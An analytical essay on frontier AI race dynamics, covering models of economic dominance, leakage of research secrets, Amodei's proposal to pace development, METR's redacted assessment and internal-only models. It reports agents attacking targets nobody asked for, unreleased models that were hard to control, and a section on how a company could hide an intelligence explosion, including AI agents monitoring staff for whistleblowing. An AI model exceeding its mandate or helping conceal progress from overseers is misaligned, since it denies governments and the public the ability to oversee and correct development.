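A company dominates a market when most customers depend on it and competitors can't easily win them back. It can charge high prices and spend the profits on its next model. It still has to pay taxes, obey courts and buy electricity, and a regulator can break it up. To dominate the world, it would have to be able to overcome every government or control the ones that matter. Hanson's UberTool scenario goes from cheap production to world takeover in a single step, but a company could dominate most industries and still be subject to the law.

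RAND's "decisive economic advantage" lies between the two. It is a lead in AI that feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance, whether or not the leader wants to dominate anyone. RAND's model has two competing economies, so it says more about the United States and China than about OpenAI and Anthropic. Better technology leads to wider use of AI, and wider use improves the technology. If hardware doesn't limit how widely each side can use AI, the lead keeps growing by itself when:

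β × ρ > (rate at which the technology lead fades) × (rate at which the lead in use fades)

β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. In one of RAND's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and each lead fades at a rate of 0.2 a year. The left side is 0.81 and the right side only 0.04, so a six-month head start grows into a huge income gap over 20 years. In another example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and the leads fade at 0.25 a year. That gives 0.005 against 0.0625, and the gap closes.

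The first example doesn't require AI that improves itself or does a job better than a person, so the model shows that lasting economic dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion. It can't show how likely that is, because β and ρ have no empirical precedent, as RAND acknowledges. RAND let both range from 0 to 1 in its simulations.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how a country could come to dominate the world without war. If economic growth kept getting faster after AI could do all human work, the leading country might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought concludes that this could happen only if the country tried hard to outgrow the others. It would have to keep its technology from spreading, for example.

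### Who could stop it?

Bostrom expected governments to monitor or take over AI projects if they thought an intelligence explosion was coming. He thought large projects would be easy to watch and small secret ones hard to find. Today's frontier developers run large projects with conspicuous data centers, and the US government has already briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's best models. But a government that took over a leading project might gain the decisive advantage itself, the case Christiano found plausible.

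In RAND's simulations, the follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small than by acting forcefully later. Late action did especially little against an intelligence explosion. If the leader's gains are private, its rivals may not realize how large the gap is until the best time to act has passed.

Weaker developers could also join forces. Kokotajlo doubted they would manage it, because he thought AI progress depended on rare, talented people talking face to face, and such collaboration is harder to arrange than ordinary trade. But if computing power accounts for most progress at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found, rivals could gain a lot just by pooling their chips. American companies could do this more easily with each other than with Chinese companies.

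### Observations that fit neither side

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to race ahead of everyone. He said Hanson expected a large population of specialized AIs that traded skills, none as broadly capable as a person, though he warned that this account might be unfair. So far, a few companies sell general models that can do many kinds of work, and the best of these models are almost equally good, which matches neither prediction.

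UberTool's plan also needed only millions of dollars, which a venture capitalist could supply, so the company could keep its main improvements to itself while it worked. Frontier developers need billions for chips and raise much of the money by selling or promising products, which rivals can study.

Under Glasswing, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to selected companies, including Google, one of its closest competitors in AI. UberTool would have kept the model to itself, and an ordinary software company would have sold it to anyone who could pay. If developers keep releasing their strongest models the way Anthropic did, much of the benefit of a private lead will go to a group of mostly American companies, and Chinese companies will be left out even if they are willing to pay.

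## Does leakage speed up the race or slow it down?

How fast developers choose to go depends partly on how long they expect their gains to stay private. Suppose a training method costs $1 billion to find and earns its finder an extra $200 million a month for as long as competitors lack it. It brings in $2.4 billion if it stays private for a year, but only $600 million if it leaks after three months, in which case the company would have done better to let someone else find it. A company that expects leaks to let it catch up within weeks also has less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to cut corners.

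But a leader can slow down for safety only if it has time to spare. A company six months ahead could spend four months testing a model and still release first. If leaks shrink its lead to two weeks, the same four months would put it well behind.

### A prize and a shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the first of these effects. Three identical labs in one country start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work toward AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

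A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A head start of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab tries to maximize:

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + value of the company without it)

In the model, going slower is safer because researchers learn more about safety before they reach each new level of capability. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce risk before a lab will accept it. He measures risk as hazard, which adds up from month to month. A hazard of 1% is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.

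If one rule sets the pace for all three labs, a month of delay has to remove only 0.25% of hazard, which is the monthly discount rate. The prize doesn't matter, since one of them will win it at any pace. A lab that chooses for itself has a much higher threshold:

number of labs × discount rate + effect of a month's head start × (number of labs − 1) × prize's share of total value

With Gan's numbers, that is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab ignores the harm its risks could do to the other two. The second, far larger term comes from the chance to take the prize from them.

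| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, and speed has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

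Now suppose every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can get ahead, so working faster no longer helps a lab win the prize. A lab that does extra research adds as much risk as before, but its work now moves all three labs forward together, each by a third as much, so the lab saves only a third as much time. These two changes lower its threshold to 0.25%, and the labs voluntarily slow to the pace in the table's last row.

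### What the publishing result depends on

The numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research. The model also leaves out revenue from customers. A share of 0.06% would nearly halt research, which no company would choose while it needed better products to sell.

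If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the coordinated pace lowers it to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the prize can no longer explain why labs would race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10% for the chance of catastrophe, though a rushed transition should be more dangerous than average.

The result also depends on delay making AI safer. If safety research taught the labs nothing, a slower pace would only expose them to dangerous models for longer, and the labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

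The strongest assumption is that labs publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and a lab that holds some research back has a reason to speed up again. Leaks are late and incomplete, so an industry with many leaks is probably closer to the row where a head start matters half as much. Even in that row, research falls from 50% of computing to 8%. But leaks may also keep a fourth lab in contention, which raises research to 95%. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger, and it leaves out the direct help that a leak gives to the lab receiving it.

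Publishing also puts Gan's three labs level because they have the same chips. In reality, the company with the most computing power would still tend to finish first, so it would still have a reason to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without slowing down.

Finally, a company's motive to race depends on how much leakage it expects, so a company that wrongly believes its secrets are safe will race as hard as if they were.

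### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

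Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each developer, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He acknowledged that being ahead helps Anthropic influence other companies but "also accelerates the field."

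Gan's model supports his view that slowing down takes coordination. If only one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut research only from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule achieves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

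Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's first essay. Karpf objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. An agreed slowdown might keep Anthropic in front, but leaks would reduce its lead because they continue while research is slow. If two American developers stopped research and each of the leader's secrets took three months to leak on average, half of the leader's private methods would reach the other developer in about two months. A leader with leaky security therefore has more to lose from a pause than its rivals do.

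### How far behind would China be if America slowed?

The most common objection to Amodei's plan is about China. Leavy (2026) called the plan "a gift to China" in a headline. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. A small advantage in models doesn't obviously turn into military domination.

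Others think America can slow down a little without losing its lead. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argued in November that it could do so for one month. A commenter pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level OpenAI had first passed six months earlier.

But a lag of six months doesn't mean that American developers could stop for six months. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. The answer depends on where Chinese capabilities come from:

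- **Home-grown capabilities** come from China's own computing power, talent and data.
- **US-derived capabilities** come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice environments, spies and returning staff, and the use of American models for research.

Home-grown progress would continue during an American slowdown, but some US-derived progress would stop because there would be fewer new American methods and models to copy.

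The earlier model of leaking ideas can illustrate how much this matters, though its numbers are invented. Its American leader finds 100 ideas a year. Its Chinese rival finds 40 and gets another 60 through leaks, so the gap stays at 60 ideas, or about seven months.

| What the leader does | Gap if leaks continue | Gap if leaks stop |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | Stays at 60 ideas | Grows by 60 ideas a year |
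| Slows to half speed | Shrinks toward 10 ideas | Grows by 10 ideas a year |
| Stops completely | Closes in 11 months | Closes in 18 months |

The leader could stop for longer than the seven-month lag suggests, because the rival would have less and less left to copy. At half speed, the leader would stay narrowly ahead indefinitely. But if the rival found 80 ideas a year on its own, a leader at half speed would soon lose its lead, even with perfect security.

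Nobody knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese developers' progress compared with other causes. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively fixable. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also credit Chinese developers' efficiency, which would be mostly home-grown. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month lag. But he attributes the pressure on Chinese developers to chip controls as well as the crackdown on distillation, so even a lag that long wouldn't show how much distillation had contributed.

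Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore keep pace with its rival using only part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. This depends on export controls holding, and on Chinese developers not pooling their chips while American developers keep theirs separate.

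### A sudden jump from pooled secrets

If secrets don't leak, they pile up separately at each company. *A small observation about the AI arms race* points out that developers with good security might together know how to train much better models than any of them could alone. If they decided to cooperate just before AI reached human level, capabilities could jump.

Suppose three developers each have 10 private methods, and each method makes training 10% more efficient. Each developer is then 2.6 times as efficient as it would be without them (1.1^10). If all 30 methods are different and work together, pooling them raises that to about 17 times, a 6.7-fold gain for each developer almost immediately. If all three developers already had five methods in common, the gain from pooling would be only 2.6-fold. Leaks and rediscovery make the sudden jump smaller by spreading the gains over the preceding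 years.

If the companies were cooperating to slow down, the jump would work against that goal. They could agree on a pace without sharing methods, but merging their projects would pool everything. Amodei's outside evaluators could also spread methods between companies if one organization had employee-like access to several of them. Gan's result on publishing has the same problem, since labs that had kept methods secret for years would all advance suddenly on the day they published them.

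### The case for tighter secrecy

A developer with a secure lead has room to be careful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model of technology races in which a large lead is best for safety, and argues that spies shrink leads and make competitors more hostile. Even someone who doesn't care which company wins might therefore want to stop espionage. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies already lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up.

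Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. As an example of weak security, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a cybersecurity startup, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking control of two employees' accounts. If a state stole an AI that could do research better than people, the leader would lose its lead just when it most needed time for safety. Harjas concludes that American developers shouldn't push the frontier until they can keep such thieves out, which would mean slowing down while they improve security.

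This case holds only if much of China's progress derives from US work, security doesn't slow research more than it protects it, and the leader uses its lead for safety rather than to get further ahead. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points, but that is the company's own account. In Gan's model, a lab free to choose its pace mostly keeps racing.

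### The case for openness

Secrecy makes winning more valuable, which gives every developer more reason to race. If developers shared their findings promptly, none could get far ahead, so each could slow down without fearing being left behind. Prompt sharing would also prevent the jump in progress that would come if developers pooled their secrets later.

American developers also benefit from what others share. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. They could lose this option if China responded to American secrecy with its own. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said he would "do nothing" about Chinese distillation and suggested "an American distillation regime," according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models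 Too?* (2026). Such a regime would help smaller American companies catch up, but it might also lead the largest ones to keep their best models internal.

Openness would slow the race only if developers shared nearly everything, and quickly. Foreign developers would also have to slow down, or have too few chips to take the lead with what they learned. Parrack's estimate of America's advantage in computing power partly supports the idea that they would have too few chips, though published methods that save computing would weaken that support.

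Developers could also publish their safety findings and keep their training methods secret. The United States similarly published an official account of the atomic bomb project that left out the most sensitive details. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that officials expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway, and wanted to show the project's tens of thousands of former employees what they could discuss. Critics objected that even a general outline would save the Soviets time. The historian Michael Gordin later judged the critics "more right than wrong."

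## From whom are the gains hidden?

Calling a developer's research gains hidden could mean that competitors don't know about them, or that governments, outside evaluators or the public don't. A gain can also be partly hidden. A group may know that it exists but not how large it is, or know its size but not the method behind it.

| Gain | Who knew it existed | Who knew its size | Who knew the method |
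|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinchilla rule for dividing a computing budget, before its publication in 2022 | Google DeepMind and some people at OpenAI and Anthropic | The same people | The same people |
| OpenAI's o1, before its release in 2024 | OpenAI's staff, and outsiders who had heard rumors | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic's research speedup in August 2026 | The public | Anthropic, and METR once it had read the private risk report | Anthropic, and METR in part |
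| Anthropic's research speedup after METR's November report | The public | The public, roughly | Anthropic, and METR in part |
| Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 | The public | The companies' staff | The companies' staff |

In *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla rule. He doesn't say whether they heard about it or worked it out themselves. Either way, three competitors knew the rule before the public did.

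Gossip can have the same effect. Buck says some AI companies are good at tracking rumors about their competitors, and he often hears about one company from friends at another. Researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important secrets. This gossip probably reaches American competitors much more than Chinese ones, whose staff have fewer friends in San Francisco.

A company may not know whom it is keeping a secret from. OpenAI said little at first about training models to reason step by step, but Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

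Governments can also know more than the public. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography before announcing them in December. Those were discoveries made with AI rather than better ways to build it, but a developer could tell a government about a research gain in the same way.

### METR's redactions

The public knows METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but can't check most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could say whether information had been removed and whether METR's findings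 depended significantly on what was missing.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR's data covered each stage of training separately and included forecasts for a future model, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration could continue.

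Such data could help both a skeptic and a competitor. Suppose METR wanted to show that a better method, rather than more chips, had improved a model. It might report that Anthropic had used only 10% more computing power for reinforcement learning while the gains from that stage had tripled. A skeptic could use those figures to check the argument, but a competitor would also learn from them that a much better way to do reinforcement learning exists, and could start looking for it.

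METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. This makes its absence a greater loss, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

How much the redactions protect Anthropic depends on what its competitors already know. If OpenAI has found the same method or heard about it, leaving it out of a report hides it only from the public and from developers with fewer contacts, including Chinese ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is already familiar to competitors, and Anthropic may not know either.

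In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. "This is a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess," White added.

Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that it could still show them to a committee in private. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

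Byrne's suggestion would reduce the dilemma but not remove it. A few more people could examine the evidence, and competitors would learn nothing unless one of those people talked. The public would still have to trust those who had seen the evidence, though no longer only METR and Anthropic.

Anthropic could also publish the evidence later. If rivals usually catch up within six months or so, data from October 2026 would be much less useful to them by the following summer. It would also be less useful to anyone deciding now what to do about AI.

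Other assessments have had similar limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public evidence METR could publish.

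Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In the private version of the August risk report, for example, Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that the speedup was below a factor of two.

### What an insider knows

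Buck tried to estimate how much employees of a frontier developer know that he doesn't. He imagined a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some months later, and asked how far ahead it would have to reach to be as useful as a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. He estimated 2.5 months. The median answer from the company employees he asked was similar, though he didn't run a proper survey.

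He considered three kinds of information:

- **Safety work.** He thinks insiders have their most important advantage here. For example, outsiders know very little about how companies train a model's character.
- **What new models can do.** Insiders sometimes learn this much earlier. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. But Buck thought companies had since begun releasing most models soon after finishing them.
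- **Training methods.** He ranked these last, partly because open-weight models reveal a lot about how developers train models.

In his estimate of 2.5 months, Buck counted only information that would help him make AI go well, so he gave little weight to the settings and data recipes that a rival would most want. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how long secrets take to reach competitors. Buck also hears more than most outsiders, so the general public is probably more than 2.5 months behind. He wrote before the reports of November 2026, when Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos.

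Buck expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, because competition was forcing companies to release models sooner. The advantage could then grow a lot if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models, and its staff might gossip less. It might also sell finished products that reveal little about the models inside them. Even if the delay stayed at 2.5 months, outsiders would miss more as progress sped up.

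### Models that stay inside

By November, insiders were saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control.

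Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when that was costly.

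The sources were anonymous and Mills gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how large the gap is. But there is public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Competitors can't distill a model that a company withholds, whether the company does so because the model is dangerous or to keep its lead. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Preparing a release slows a company's research, because it has to build safeguards, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Getting to much more powerful AI first might also be worth far more than another few months of sales.

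Patel also thinks it makes no sense to call a model too dangerous for the public and then let it build its successor. Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days.

This would stop a company from building several generations in secret, using each one to help build the next. But it would also give rivals 90 days to distill each model before its developer could use it for research. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. That would make it less useful to a rival's researchers, but the rival could still train on its answers to other questions.

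### Could a software intelligence explosion stay secret?

A company whose AI was improving itself very quickly might not want anyone to know. Competitors might race harder if they found out, and a government might shut the project down or take it over.

Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people know about them. If AI agents did most of the work, far fewer people would need to know. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of telling outsiders. Someone will almost certainly talk if 1,000 people know, but the chance falls to about 39% if only 50 do. The company could also monitor its agents constantly and erase their memories, which it couldn't do to its staff. It could use some of the agents to watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing.

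Outsiders might not be able to detect the explosion from physical evidence. A data center full of research agents looks much like one that serves customers, and the company could have built most of its data centers before the explosion began. It could pay its bills by selling weaker models. If an employee warned the public, many people might dismiss the warning as the usual hype about AI. An explosion that lasted only a few months could be over before outsiders agreed on whether it was happening.

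A company might struggle to keep its gains hidden. An employee could provide proof, such as internal messages or records of the AI's research. Foreign intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to look, and if only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, governments would know which ones to watch. Investors also might not keep paying for a project whose results they couldn't see.

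So far, companies haven't kept their acceleration secret. Amodei announced in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, METR published an estimate, and more than two dozen people talked to Axios. This is only modest evidence about a later stage, when a company might need far fewer people. Even then, the existence of an explosion would be harder to hide than how it worked, because one person can reveal that it is under way, while a rival that wants to copy it needs the methods and probably the chips.

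### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 with a clear view on whether companies would release such models, ten expected them not to, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or circumstances.

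| Reason | Favors | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | Keeping it internal | 12 |
| The company needs its limited computing power for research | Keeping it internal | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse the model | Keeping it internal | 6 |
| The company needs revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| The government would step in | Release | 7 |
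| The company's culture or business model favors openness | Release | 6 |
| Customers have valuable uses for the model | Release | 4 |
| The company couldn't keep its advantage secret anyway | Release | 3 |

A startup founder thought people overestimated how likely secrecy is, because AI companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue. But the companies could also bring in revenue by selling weaker models.

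One researcher at a frontier company expected the FBI to "raid" a developer that kept such a system to itself. Others expected more gradual steps, such as required evaluations and access for government agencies. The government could respond in either way only if it found out in time.

The few who doubted that companies could keep their advantage pointed to staff changing jobs, espionage, and competitors making the same discoveries. Mostly rivals would learn of the gains through these routes, so the public could remain unaware of a method that every leading American developer was already using.

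The table shows how often each reason came up, not how convincing it was. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted weren't a random sample. One author sorted the reasons, and nobody independently checked the sorting. The interviews took place before Project Glasswing, which was neither a full release nor purely internal use.

### What developers have to disclose

According to Buck, California's SB 53 requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. The office should therefore learn about dangerous internal models even if the public doesn't. But a company can report on risks without explaining the methods behind a model or how much it has sped up research.

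Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised employee-like access, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. He also wants legislation to cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Access alone won't inform the public if companies can redact what the evaluators write, as Anthropic did with METR.

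Several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to report how far they had automated AI research. A law could require developers to give the government their internal models' test scores and their best estimate of how much automation has sped up their research, while letting them keep their training methods secret.
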